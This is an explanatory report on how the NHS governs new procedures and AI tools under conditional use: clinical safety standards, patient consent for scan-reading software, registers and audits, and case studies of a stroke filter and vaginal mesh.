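A hospital that wants to install an AI tool has to deal with two safety standards published by the Data Coordination Board, DCB0129 and DCB0160. They apply to health software generally, from electronic patient records to programs that read scans.

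DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify the ways in which its product could harm patients, reduce those risks and document the work. DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer's safety case, its collected evidence that it has dealt with the risks, can serve every customer. Each hospital must then make its own assessment, because the same program may be safe in one department and dangerous in another with different staff and computer systems. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out this assessment.

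On paper this is more demanding than special arrangements. A surgeon has to inform the governance lead, while a hospital installing software has to document what could go wrong and what it has done to address those risks. DCB0160 also covers updates and removal of the product, which NICE's definition of conditional use does not mention. But both standards are about managing risk, and a hospital could meet them without learning whether the tool benefits patients. DCB0129 forms part of the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, NHS England's wider framework for assessing digital products.

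According to NHS England, health bodies need only "have regard to" the existing versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, the same phrase that the NHS contract uses for NICE's guidance on procedures. Oskrochi and colleagues, however, describe the standards as legal requirements, and official advice for adopters, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, labels compliance "legally required". Since July 2025 the law has allowed for information standards that health bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 it has allowed such standards to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects future versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 to use these stronger powers. Its consultation on revising the two standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

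Compliance is poor. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 responded. They reported 14,747 deployments of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the deployments with usable data, about 17% had safety cases under both standards and about 70% had none under either. No central body monitors compliance. One trust said it reviewed older systems only when they were being developed further or after a serious incident.

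These figures cover all digital products, so the rate for AI tools alone could be better or worse. They also measure documentation rather than safety itself. A program that has run for 15 years without a safety case may be safe, and a hospital can fill in a template without thinking about the risks. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services and would gain from stricter enforcement. Even so, the organisations supplied the numbers themselves, and their answers suggest that the approval system is not working. Full compliance is achievable, since thirteen organisations reported it, including one with 50 products in use.

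A follow-up analysis suggests that staffing is part of the explanation. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that NHS trusts averaged the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers. The trusts' comments indicated that even this was an overestimate, because officers usually did the work on top of other duties. In the original survey, Oskrochi and colleagues found an average of 107 deployments per trust, excluding ambulance services, and they put the usual training for a safety officer at 9 to 12 hours. The follow-up researchers want the CQC to enforce the standards.

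The standards also predate most of the AI now in hospitals. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, health organisations and safety officers, and all 11 identified AI governance as one of the gaps. They also wanted better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply.

The duty to notify a governance lead transfers easily to AI, since hospitals already have a comparable official and a more detailed procedure. The trial period that one hospital used for surgeons would need changing. A busy department could put 20 scans through a program in a morning, and if one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 does, in which case the hospital would learn nothing about missed cancers. To expect even 20 cancers, it would have to run the program on 2,000 scans, preferably with radiologists reading every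 scan as usual until the committee had seen the results.

### Consent when software reads every scan

Consent transfers much less easily to AI tools. Special arrangements rely on a surgeon discussing one operation with a patient, who can decline it. When a program reads every scan in a department, there is no such meeting. The radiologist may never see the patient, and the radiographer who does, or the family doctor who ordered the scan, may know little about the program. Spending two minutes explaining the software to each of 1,000 patients a week would take about 33 hours of staff time. Two minutes is also too short to explain conflicting studies to a patient.

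Whether a patient can refuse depends on what the software does.

| What the software does | What happens if one patient refuses |
|---|---|
| Gives a second opinion on scans that a radiologist also reads | The radiologist reads that scan alone |
| Sorts the queue so that urgent scans come first | Staff place that scan in the queue by hand, but the software still moves other patients ahead of it |
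| Clears normal scans that no radiologist will read | The hospital has to find a radiologist to read that scan |

In the first case, patients can easily refuse, as long as the software can skip a scan. In the second, they can refuse only partly, because their wait depends on how the software ranks everyone else. In the third, they can refuse only while the hospital keeps enough radiologists to do the work. A hospital that bought the software because it was short of radiologists might offer patients the software now or a radiologist in six weeks, which few would consider a free choice.

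The obvious substitute for individual consent is a notice explaining the software in the appointment letter, on the hospital's website and in the waiting room. To replace the consent discussion, the hospital would have to tell patients that the evidence is uncertain, what the software decides, and whether a person also looks at the scan. A poster announcing that the department uses AI to improve care would make a cautious recommendation look like an endorsement.

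A notice tells patients about the software but doesn't let them refuse it. An opt-out would, but only if patients hear about it before the scan, can use it without arguing with anyone, and do not wait much longer as a result. The hospital would also need a way to mark the request so that the software skips the scan. Some patients could not opt out. A person who arrives unconscious with a suspected stroke, for example, cannot read a notice, and staff will not delay a brain scan to find a relative who can. For such patients, the hospital has to decide in advance whether to use the software, and it can tell them afterwards.

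The case for asking each patient for consent is strongest when software replaces a human reader, because there may then be nobody to catch an error before it affects the patient's care. If a radiologist still reads every scan in full, clear notice with an opt-out seems enough. But the second situation can drift towards the first if the radiologist comes to trust the software and looks only briefly at scans it marks as normal, while patients are still told that a doctor reads them all.

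An opt-out also limits harm less than consent does. When surgeons explain that the evidence for an operation is limited, some patients decline, so fewer people are exposed if the operation turns out to be harmful. Hardly anyone is likely to opt out of software they have read about in an appointment letter, so the decision to expose patients rests almost entirely with the hospital's committee. The committee should include people who can speak for patients, and it should be able to restrict the software to one department or one type of scan at first. Patient safety therefore depends more on local approval, in a health service where most of the software with usable records has no documented safety assessment.

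## How audits and registers are meant to supply the missing evidence

Once a hospital has approved a procedure and a patient has agreed to it, someone has to record what happens. NICE gives clinicians three ways to do this. They can enter patients into an ongoing trial, send data to a named register, or audit their own results using a NICE template. These options differ in who does the work and whether anyone outside the hospital sees the results.

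### Trial, register or local audit

NICE's committee can recommend that clinicians enter their patients into a trial, but only if a suitable one is already recruiting or about to start. The committee first considers whether the trial is viable, measures the right outcomes, and is open to clinicians who are not already involved. The researchers collect and analyse the data, and the trial's funder pays for this. A randomised trial can also show whether the procedure works.

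The committee can instead ask clinicians to send data on every patient to a register. It may name an existing register, ask for changes to one, or call for a new one. The data are meant to inform NICE's next review of the guidance, show how widely surgeons are using the procedure, and encourage hospitals to look at their own results. NICE sometimes commissions an academic group to set up a national register, usually to study long-term results. It does not pay hospitals for the staff time spent entering cases. For products in early-use assessment, by contrast, NICE makes companies responsible for organising the funding.

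Where no data collection exists, NICE supplies an audit template. In 2007 it published one for fetal cystoscopy, in which doctors pass a small telescope into an unborn baby's bladder to find and treat a blockage. The treating team records data on the procedure and reviews its effectiveness after 10 patients or 12 months, whichever comes first. Only two of the template's 11 criteria have targets: every woman should give written consent, and a team of specialists should assess every case. NICE had too little evidence to set targets for the other nine, which cover whether the procedure worked and what harm it did. In the only study it cited on emptying the baby's bladder, the procedure succeeded in 1 of 11 cases.

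A hospital using this template could tell whether it had obtained consent properly, but not whether its results were good. That is hard to avoid with a new procedure, because nobody yet knows what results are normal. The hospital could find out only by comparing its results with those of other hospitals, and the template has no provision for that. The team discusses the findings locally and reports progress to the trust's board and adverse events to a national safety agency, but the template does not include sending the rest of the results to NICE.

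The audit template is also optional. NICE's *Further information*, the closing part of one piece of guidance, requires special arrangements for audit but describes the audit tool as "for use at local discretion". In the older version of its manual, NICE said that these tools were designed to help individual units and that the committee would always prefer hospitals to publish their results, ideally together. Because the committee relies mainly on published evidence, a hospital can meet all the requirements of special arrangements without contributing anything to the next review.

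### NICE's standards for a register

Before recommending an established register, NICE is supposed to confirm that it meets four standards.

| Standard | What NICE looks for | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The register holds every known case, whichever device the surgeon used | Sales figures or routine hospital data to check the total against, and anonymised data that others can analyse | Surgeons leave out their failures |
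| It records relevant outcomes and patient characteristics | Regulators or NICE, and the professions, help to design it; it logs changes to the device or procedure | Results from an old model hide problems with a new one |
| It has independent oversight | An independent steering group, no commercial control of the data, and a commitment to publish whatever the result | A company buries bad results |
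| It complies with data protection law | Staff keep the data accurate and secure, and no longer than necessary | Patients' records leak or serve other purposes |

The first standard depends on a denominator, an independent count of how many patients had the procedure. Suppose a register holds 900 cases and 9 deaths, a death rate of 1%. If sales figures show that surgeons performed 1,200 procedures, 300 cases are missing. If 21 of the missing patients died, the true death rate is 2.5%. Without the sales figures, nobody would know that any cases were missing.

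A register that meets the standards can also influence guidance sooner. NICE is more likely to show the committee a register's unpublished data if the register meets the standards and NICE's guidance asked for the data.

### How good the recommended registers were

*Assessing the quality of health technology registers for national guidance development* (Mandeville, Patrick and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the registers that NICE recommended in its guidance on procedures between 2003 and 2016, and found 28. That is far fewer than the 185 special arrangements recommendations that Carroll and colleagues counted up to 2018, although some registers served several procedures. Most of the other procedures probably depended on local audit or research.

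Mandeville and colleagues excluded four registers and contacted the other 24 up to four times each. Seventeen replied. The researchers scored each of these from zero to two on seven criteria: whether outsiders could find its contact details and data, how quickly it responded, whether it had published data on the procedure, whether it checked that it held every case, whether it recorded the right things, whether it had independent oversight, and whether it protected patients' data. The mean total was 8.5 out of 14, and the range was 4 to 14.

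Nearly half of the registers had published no data, while over 40% had published in peer-reviewed journals. More than half could not confirm that anyone routinely monitored their coverage and validated the data. Most had an independent steering group, so their governance was generally better than their data. Large registers tended to do well on every measure and small ones badly. This is a problem for conditional use because a register for a new procedure will usually start small.

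The scores measure what registers could demonstrate, which may be less than what they did. A register that said it recorded every case without giving supporting detail scored zero for coverage. But the mean leaves out the seven registers that never replied, which seem unlikely to have been better run. The researchers all worked for NICE or were on placement there, so they had little reason to make its registers look bad. They asked how registers made changes to their own datasets, but did not score whether registers logged changes to the device, a part of NICE's standards that matters a good deal for devices.

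NICE had checked many of these registers against its standards before recommending them. Either the checks were lenient or the registers fell short of their plans. Mandeville and colleagues concluded that only a limited number were mature enough to inform funding decisions, and they called for a standardised tool to assess registers before recommending them. The current manual keeps the same four standards.

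### Operations that hospital data cannot identify

Routine hospital data can show how many times a procedure was performed only if the procedure has its own code. NHS hospitals record operations with codes from the OPCS-4 classification, which are also used in national statistics. If a new technique shares a code with an old one, nobody can use those statistics to count it or compare its results.

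One hospital decision-maker whom Lourenco and colleagues interviewed in 2008 said there had been "great concerns" about coblation tonsillectomy, in which surgeons remove the tonsils with a device that breaks down tissue at a lower temperature than other electrical methods. But the interviewee said the hospital could not tell from its data how many of them its surgeons were doing. Lourenco and colleagues attributed poor monitoring mainly to a lack of codes, registers and resources.

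A national audit in 2003 collected data on 33,921 tonsillectomies performed with various techniques. According to *What Are the Trends in Tonsillectomy Techniques in Wales?*, the odds of returning to the operating theatre, adjusted for other differences, were 2.84 times as high after coblation as after removal with ordinary steel instruments. The audit recorded which technique each patient had, which made this comparison possible.

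By 2009/10 coblation had its own code in the national statistics, but the code soon became too broad because surgeons developed a newer form of the operation that leaves the outer capsule of the tonsil in place. The studies that report less bleeding concern only this newer form. As Reid, Beech and colleagues explain in *Return to theatre for post-tonsillectomy haemorrhage in children has not fallen* (2025), the national data did not distinguish the two forms until 2023/24. Even then, hospitals recorded 8,005 of that year's 12,338 coblation operations on children under the old code, which could mean either form.

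NICE and NHS England now work out the most suitable codes for each piece of guidance on procedures, the committee reviews them, and NICE asks for a new code where none fits. NICE's *Electrosurgery (diathermy and coblation) for tonsillectomy* lists one code for the newer form of coblation and another for coblation not classified elsewhere. Some procedures still have no code of their own. For one that involves an implant, NICE's *Clinical classification codes* (2023) tells hospitals to choose codes case by case, depending on where the surgeon placed the implant and what else was done. Anyone counting these operations nationally would need another way to identify them.

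### A national record of implants

Hospitals in England now have a legal duty to report implants, the biggest change since Mandeville and colleagues' survey. In 2020 a review chaired by Baroness Cumberlege examined two medicines and an implanted device that patients had raised serious concerns about. It recommended a central database to record every implanted device at the time of the operation, with links to registers that track patients' outcomes. NHS England set up a programme in 2022 to do this and to bring existing registers together.

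NHS England's *Medical Devices Outcomes Registry (MDOR)* describes the resulting database, which began taking submissions in April 2024. Every organisation that provides NHS-funded care must report the implants it uses in the higher-risk device classes, IIb and III. The database records the patient, clinician, hospital, operation and device. Reporting is voluntary for privately funded operations. The NHS requirement is much firmer than special arrangements, under which data collection is only advised.

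A minister told Parliament that 69 providers had joined by 26 March 2024, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2024). NHS England's *Outcomes and Registries Programme* set a target of at least 90% of NHS providers submitting data by 30 April 2026. It gives two totals for the devices recorded, 4 million during 2025/26 and about 2.6 million by the end of December 2025, without explaining the difference.

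Neither total shows how complete the database is. NHS England estimates that over 2 million patients a year have a procedure involving a high-risk device. At that rate, hospitals would have treated about 3.5 million patients between April 2024 and December 2025, so 2.6 million devices would fall well short. The comparison is rough because some of those patients may have had devices that the database does not cover.

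The database should help hospitals trace patients when an implant turns out to be faulty, which is difficult when the details are scattered across paper notes. It does less for procedures that leave nothing in the body. Coblation and focused ultrasound for breast lumps fall outside it, as does software that reads scans. NHS England's programme also includes some non-device registers, such as one for inflammatory bowel disease. But according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the programme covers registers that NHS England funds and is not centralising all clinical registries. A specialist society that wants a register for a new operation may still have to find the money itself.

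### Questions that uncontrolled data can answer

A register of a single procedure has no comparison group, but its size helps detect rare harms. If a complication affects one patient in a thousand, a hospital that treats 50 patients has about a 5% chance of seeing a case, while a register of 10,000 patients would include about ten. The evidence that the procedure caused a complication is strongest when the complication would hardly ever happen otherwise, as when a device breaks inside the body. A heart attack six months after an operation is harder to interpret, because some patients would have had one anyway.

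Routine data can also show how fast a procedure is spreading. Reid and colleagues examined 359,241 tonsillectomies in children aged 14 or under in England and found that coblation's share rose from 7% in 2009/10 to 47% in 2023/24. Growth like this would matter to a committee that had allowed a procedure on the assumption that few surgeons would use it.

Registers can also identify hospitals with unusually bad results, though chance produces false alarms when numbers are small. If 40 hospitals each treat 20 patients and the true complication rate is 5% everywhere, about three of them will have a rate of 15% or more by chance. Some hospitals also take sicker patients, which can make their results worse. An outlying result is a reason to investigate a hospital, but the investigation may find nothing wrong.

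### Why they rarely show that a procedure works

Tonsillectomy also shows how hard it is to judge benefit from routine records. Supporters of the newer form of coblation expected it to reduce bleeding, but Reid and colleagues found no clear correlation between the use of coblation and the share of children who needed another operation to stop bleeding. That share was 0.79% in 2009/10 and 0.85% in 2023/24.

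If the risk with other techniques had stayed at 0.8% and coblation had halved it, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.6%. The figures are therefore evidence against a large benefit only if nothing else changed, and something evidently did. Between 2012/13 and 2013/14 the rate jumped from 0.71% to 1.00%, while coblation's share rose by less than three percentage points. Reid and colleagues could not work out what had happened because the published totals did not link each bleed to the technique used or show why each child had surgery.

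Better records would solve part of this problem, but they would not remove selection, because surgeons choose whom to treat and may offer a new procedure to patients who would have done well anyway. Suppose that 2% of fitter patients and 10% of frailer patients die within a year, whatever treatment they have. If four in five patients who get the new procedure are fitter, 3.6% of them will die. If only one in five patients on the usual treatment is fitter, 8.4% of them will die. The new procedure will appear to more than halve the death rate even though it has no effect on deaths. Analysts can adjust for fitness if the register records it, but surgeons also act on impressions they don't record.

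The choice of surgeons matters as well. Reid and colleagues cite one surgeon's series of 1,257 children who had the newer form of coblation, none of whom went back to theatre for bleeding. The series cannot separate the effect of the technique from that of the surgeon's experience.

Missing follow-up can also make success rates misleading. If 100 patients have a procedure, 70 come back for a check-up and 63 of those are better, a hospital may report a success rate of 90%. The true rate could be anywhere from 63%, if none of the other 30 improved, to 93%, if all of them did. Patients may not return because they feel well, went to another hospital to have the problem put right, or died. Teams completing the fetal cystoscopy template are asked to find out whether each child has needed dialysis or a kidney transplant by the age of five, by which time the family may have moved or another hospital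 may have taken over the child's care.

Uncontrolled data can be convincing when doctors know what happens without treatment and patients do far better with it. If nearly every untreated patient dies within weeks and most treated patients are alive a year later, the procedure probably works. Few procedures under special arrangements are like that. More often, the hoped-for benefit is modest and the patients could have had another treatment.

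A register can supply a comparison if it covers every treatment for a condition, not just the new one, as the 2003 tonsillectomy audit did. Surgeons had chosen the technique, so selection could still distort that comparison. But a register of coblation patients alone could not have produced the audit's warning about coblation.

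## Two devices under special arrangements: a stroke filter and vaginal mesh

NICE put vaginal mesh under special arrangements in 2008 and a stroke filter in 2019. Surgeons implanted the mesh permanently to repair a prolapse. Cardiologists place the filter in the arteries to the brain while they replace a heart valve, then remove it at the end. Researchers eventually tested both devices in large trials, and neither did what doctors had hoped. The filter did little harm, but the mesh left some women with lasting injuries.

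### A filter that catches debris

The aortic valve controls the flow of blood out of the heart. If it narrows, doctors can replace it without opening the chest by passing a new valve along a blood vessel, usually from the top of the leg, and fixing it inside the old one. This is called transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI), or TAVR in the United States. UK hospitals performed 10,367 of these operations in 2024–25, according to NICE's *Percutaneous insertion of a cerebral protection device during TAVI for preventing stroke* (2026), the scope for a review now under way. Fitting the valve can dislodge bits of calcium or tissue, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. In one British study of 8,652 operations, 205 patients (2.4%) had a stroke before leaving hospital.

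Most of the research is on one device, Boston Scientific's Sentinel. A doctor threads it through an artery in the right arm and opens two small filters, one in each of two arteries that supply the brain. *Cerebral Embolic Protection during Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Kapadia and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial behind its US approval, in which the filters caught debris in 99% of patients. But the reduction in new brain damage on scans was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to measure the effect on strokes.

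In 2019, NICE's committee recommended special arrangements for filters. It found no major safety concerns beyond those of TAVI itself but judged the evidence on preventing strokes inconclusive. NICE noted that most of the evidence came from one type of device and that the studies had limited power to measure rare outcomes. It asked for patients' views and received none.

NICE added several conditions to the usual notice to the governance lead and discussion with the patient:

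- the team that decides whether a patient should have TAVI also decides about the filter;
- only specialised centres use it, with trained staff and with heart and blood vessel surgeons available in an emergency;
- doctors enter every patient in the UK TAVI registry.

This is a strong version of special arrangements because the registry already existed and covers TAVI in general, so patients who had no filter can serve as a comparison.

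### Why audit could not settle the question

Even so, nobody could have found out from audits whether filters prevent strokes. Suppose a hospital performs TAVI on 150 patients a year and 3% of them have a stroke, an average of 4.5 strokes a year. If every patient got a filter and filters prevented a third of strokes, the average would fall to 3. Chance alone can change the yearly count by more than that difference of 1.5. The hospital would have three strokes or fewer in about 34% of years even if filters did nothing, and five or more in about 18% of years even if they prevented a third of strokes.

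The researchers who planned BHF PROTECT-TAVI, the British trial, calculated how many patients would be enough. They wanted 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it was real, and they accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm if it was not. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

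*p*₁ is the stroke rate without a filter and *p*₂ is the rate with one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 3% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,820 patients per group. In *Routine cerebral embolic protection in transcatheter aortic valve implantation*, Kharbanda, Perkins and colleagues (2023) calculated a total of 7,652 patients, which they raised to 7,730 to allow for 1% dropping out. The hospital in the example would need more than 51 years to treat that many patients, and half of them would have to be treated without a filter.

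Pooling every hospital's records would not have helped much, because so few patients had a filter outside the trial. NICE puts the share at around 2% to 3% of TAVI operations, or 200 to 310 patients a year at the 2024–25 volume. At a stroke rate of 2%, these patients would have four to six strokes a year between them, about as many as one busy hospital's audit would record.

If hospitals had instead adopted filters for everyone in 2022, analysts comparing stroke rates before and after would probably have credited the filters with a fall that happened without any general move to them. The trial's results paper, *Routine cerebral embolic protection during transcatheter aortic-valve implantation* (Kharbanda, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), cites registry figures for strokes in hospital of 1.9% in 2021–22 and 1.4% in 2022–23, a fall of about a quarter. According to the British Heart Foundation's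 *Heart valve disease*, strokes after TAVI have probably become less common because the valves and the way doctors fit them have improved.

Routine hospital statistics were even worse. In 2024–25, hospitals in England recorded only 60 procedures under the code for mechanical protection of an artery against debris. But the registry shows doctors used filters in over 8% of UK TAVI operations in August 2024, which would be about 70 patients in that month alone.

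### The two trials

Two randomised trials, both using Sentinel, supplied the comparison that the registry could not.

| | PROTECTED TAVR | BHF PROTECT-TAVI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and centres | 3,000 at 51 centres in North America, Europe and Australia | 7,635 at 33 UK centres |
| Recruitment | February 2020 to January 2022 | October 2020 to October 2024 |
| Effect it was planned to detect | Strokes fall from 4% to 2% | Strokes fall from 3% to 2% |
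| Strokes with a filter | 34 of 1,501 (2.3%) | 81 of 3,795 (2.1%) |
| Strokes without a filter | 43 of 1,499 (2.9%) | 82 of 3,799 (2.2%) |
| Disabling strokes with a filter | 8 (0.5%) | 47 (1.2%) |
| Disabling strokes without a filter | 20 (1.3%) | 53 (1.4%) |

Both trials counted strokes within 72 hours of the operation, or before the patient went home if that was sooner.

In PROTECTED TAVR, a neurologist or another neurology professional examined every patient before and after the operation. Boston Scientific paid for the trial and analysed the results, and a separate company checked the statistics. Strokes were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had less statistical power than planned. The difference in strokes could have been due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 percentage points fewer strokes with the filter to 0.5 more.

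The result for disabling strokes was harder to dismiss. There were 8 with the filter and 20 without, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. But this was one of several secondary outcomes, the researchers had not adjusted for testing so many, and the finding rested on only 28 strokes. Kapadia and colleagues warned against treating such differences as definitive. A cardiologist who read the paper in 2022 could still have reasonably concluded that filters might prevent disabling strokes.

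The team running the British trial drew a different conclusion. In *BHF PROTECT-TAVI*, a bulletin about the result, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) acknowledged the possible effect on disabling strokes but said the evidence was insufficient to recommend routine use. It said the trial urgently needed to finish recruiting because no other trial under way addressed the question. The two teams had agreed to combine their data before anyone on either side saw results by treatment group.

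The British Heart Foundation, a charity, funded BHF PROTECT-TAVI. Boston Scientific contributed support for the filters but had no part in designing, running or reporting the trial. Any adult due to have TAVI for a narrowed valve could join if their doctor thought a filter would suit them. Each day after the operation, staff asked each patient eight questions to check for signs of a stroke, and did a fuller assessment if any answer was worrying. Patients and their doctors knew who had a filter, but the committee that confirmed the strokes did not.

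Strokes were again rarer than expected. In February 2024 the combined rate was 2.0%, and the researchers raised their target by about 2,000 patients, to 9,712, to detect a smaller difference, a fall from 2.4% to 1.6%. After 134 strokes, the independent monitoring committee found that the results already ruled out a 40% reduction and recommended stopping. Recruitment ended on 9 October 2024 without the additional patients, and the team reported in March 2025 that filters had not reduced strokes.

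The trial stopped before reaching either target, but its results were enough to answer the original question. The risk of stroke with a filter was 0.99 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.34). This interval excludes 0.67, the ratio the trial was planned to detect, though a reduction of a fifth remains possible.

The promising reduction in disabling strokes seen in 2022 nearly disappeared, with 47 in one group and 53 in the other. The committee's view of safety held up fairly well. Kharbanda and colleagues counted 24 serious adverse events with the filter and 13 without. After discharge, more filter patients had complications where a tube had entered an artery (27 against 13), but almost all of these were minor.

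No hospital could have seen any of this from its own patients alone. Leeds General Infirmary recruited the most patients, 1,074, according to the trial's web page (LSHTM, *BHF PROTECT-TAVI*). If half of them had a filter and strokes occurred at the trial's average rates, Leeds would have had about 11 strokes with filters and 12 without. The median centre recruited 152 patients and would have had one or two strokes in each group.

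### What the pooled data add

Adding the two papers' counts gives 115 strokes among 5,296 patients with a filter (2.2%) and 125 among 5,298 without (2.4%). Of these, 55 (1.0%) and 73 (1.4%) were disabling. Kharbanda presented a full pooled analysis in May 2025. The conference report, Cardiovascular News' *EuroPCR 2025* (2025), gives similar percentages but appears to have swapped the two groups, since it lists more disabling strokes with the filter but also reports that the filter may reduce them.

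The analysis also shows how an audit could have overstated the filter's benefit. With the groups the right way round, 1.7% of patients whose filters both stayed in place for the whole operation had a stroke, about a quarter less than the 2.3% of those without a filter. In the British trial, doctors managed to fit the filters fully in 81% of the patients assigned to have them. Awkward or diseased arteries are one reason for failure, and patients who have them may also be more likely to have a stroke. Leaving these patients out of the filter group but not the other makes the filter look better than it is, and Kharbanda himself warned of this bias. When the researchers adjusted for failed placements in a way that kept the random comparison intact, they found no effect.

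A hospital that audited its successful filter cases and compared them with everyone else would have made the same mistake, with no randomised result to correct it.

*Imaging and Clinical Outcomes with Sentinel Cerebral Embolic Protection During TAVR* (Lingamsetty, Kritya and colleagues, 2026) combined four trials with 10,986 patients. Patients treated with the filter had an estimated 12% fewer strokes, but the confidence interval runs from 31% fewer to 12% more. For disabling strokes, the interval runs from 59% fewer to 14% more. The filter may therefore have a small benefit or none.

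Filters may help only some patients, and in 2019 NICE asked for research on how to select them. In *Routine cerebral embolic protection in transcatheter aortic valve implantation*, Cader and Calik (2025), two cardiologists commenting on the British trial, point out that no subgroup benefited, including patients with severely calcified valves. They suggest that the device's design may partly explain this, because it protects only part of the brain's blood supply. Kharbanda suspects that a combination of factors puts people at high risk, which analysing one factor at a time would miss. Any such combination would need its own trial.

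### Recruiting while doctors could already use the filter

The York economists' main worry about approval with research was that approval would prevent the research. In this case, the research went ahead. The BHF PROTECT-TAVI trial opened more than six months ahead of target, during the Covid-19 pandemic. All but one of the UK's 33 NHS centres joined, and the trial recruited 29.6% of all TAVI patients at the participating centres.

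The main reason is probably that the filter was not easy to get, even with permission to use it. According to the British Heart Foundation, filters were relatively expensive, required extra training and were not in routine NHS use before the trial. The trial offered hospitals supported devices, and Boston Scientific trained the new centres and gave each of them ten filters for practice. A doctor who wanted to use filters therefore had more to gain by joining the trial than by staying out, and a patient who joined had a 50% chance of getting one.

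Wider use of the filter might have made recruitment harder, but experience in the US suggests that only much wider use would have done so. After the filter's approval there, doctors used one in about 13% of TAVI operations, and the PROTECTED TAVR trial still recruited its 3,000 patients in two years.

There is less evidence that conditional use helped. Thirteen centres had used Sentinel before the trial began, which might have given researchers experienced operators. But Kharbanda and colleagues found that centres had similar success placing the filters in their first 100 cases and in later ones, so that experience may not have mattered much. NICE's verdict of "inconclusive" was also useful, because Kharbanda and colleagues cited it in the design paper as part of the case for a trial. A research-only recommendation would have supported the same argument and ruled out using Sentinel outside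 the trial at the 13 centres.

The trial happened because a charity paid for it and the hospitals agreed on one protocol. NICE had encouraged further research but had not named a trial, so it can take little credit for this one.

The condition that NICE did set, entry in the registry, still had some value because it gave the researchers a national stroke rate to compare with their own. The rate in the trial's control group was 2.2%, higher than the registry's, which reassured them that they had not missed strokes. The difference may also mean that the registry missed some, although trial patients may have differed from other patients or been checked more closely.

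### Seven years under the same wording

NICE said in 2019 that it might update the guidance when more evidence appeared. It did not change the recommendation after PROTECTED TAVR, which was sensible because a larger British trial was still recruiting. The results of that trial came out on 30 March 2025, and NICE selected the topic for review 11 days later.

After that the process slowed down. Work began in December 2025, and NICE settled the scope in March 2026. As of July 2026, NICE planned to hold the first committee meeting that month, consult the public in September and October, hold a second meeting on 12 November and publish new guidance on 11 February 2027. If NICE keeps to this timetable, the revised recommendation will come more than 22 months after the trial's results.

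In the meantime, the 2019 recommendations have stayed in force unchanged, although NICE has renumbered the guidance from 650 to HealthTech guidance 515. NICE states on the page that a review is in progress, but also gives the date "Last reviewed: 27 April 2026". A doctor who read the page that spring could easily have concluded that NICE had assessed the evidence a few weeks earlier and still found it inconclusive. By then, more than a year had passed since a trial of 7,635 patients found no benefit from routine use.

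This matters most for consent. In 2019 an honest doctor would have told a patient that nobody knew whether filters prevented strokes. In late 2022 the doctor might have mentioned a possible reduction in disabling strokes, and from March 2025 should have said that a much larger trial had found no benefit. NICE's wording would have been right only for the 2019 conversation.

The delay has probably done little damage. Filter use fell from over 8% of TAVI operations in August 2024 to under 1% that November. The timing shows that it fell because the trial had stopped, since nobody outside the trial yet knew the results. NICE says that use outside the trial remains at 2% to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with the November figure. On either figure, at most a few hundred patients a year are having an extra step in their operation that probably does not help them and rarely harms them.

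The committee's decision is also harder than the British result alone would suggest, because NICE's guidance covers every make of filter and the large trials tested only Sentinel. Other filters deflect debris instead of catching it, or cover all three main arteries leaving the aorta. Trials of two newer devices are due to finish in 2027 with about 500 patients each. At a stroke rate of 2%, each trial would record about ten strokes in total, far too few to show whether the device prevents any. Restricting all filters because of Sentinel may hold back a better one, but if the committee keeps conditional use open for the newer designs, the NHS could spend another seven years collecting cases that cannot show whether they prevent strokes.

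### Mesh for vaginal prolapse

In a prolapse, the bladder, bowel or womb drops from its usual position and bulges into the vagina, often years after childbirth. The traditional operation uses stitches to tighten the woman's own tissue. It fails often enough that surgeons looked for something stronger, and in the 2000s many began to reinforce the repair with synthetic mesh inserted through the vagina.

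NICE allowed vaginal mesh repair under special arrangements in June 2008. The committee thought that mesh might hold better than stitches alone, but it had little evidence on long-term results and knew that complications could be serious. In December 2017 NICE replaced that guidance and restricted the procedure to research because of the safety concerns and the lack of good long-term evidence.

Audit is much less likely to catch a problem with mesh than with a stroke filter. The filter leaves the body within hours, and most strokes happen within a day of the procedure. Mesh stays in the body, and it can wear through the wall of the vagina or cause chronic pain and pain during sex years after the operation. Tissue grows into it, so removing it is difficult, and removing all of it is sometimes impossible. A woman with such a complication may go to her family doctor, a pain clinic or a surgeon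 in another city. The surgeon who put the mesh in may never hear of it and so record the repair as a success.

Conditional use did not prevent a trial in this case either. While the 2008 guidance was in force, British researchers ran PROSPECT, a large randomised trial that compared ordinary repair with repair using mesh or a biological graft. The results, published at the end of 2016, showed that two years after surgery, women with mesh were no better off than women who had the ordinary operation, and more than one in ten women with mesh had a complication from it. NICE changed its recommendation about a year later, when surgeons had been implanting mesh under special arrangements for more than nine years. The trial's two-year follow-up was too short to reveal the harms that appeared later.

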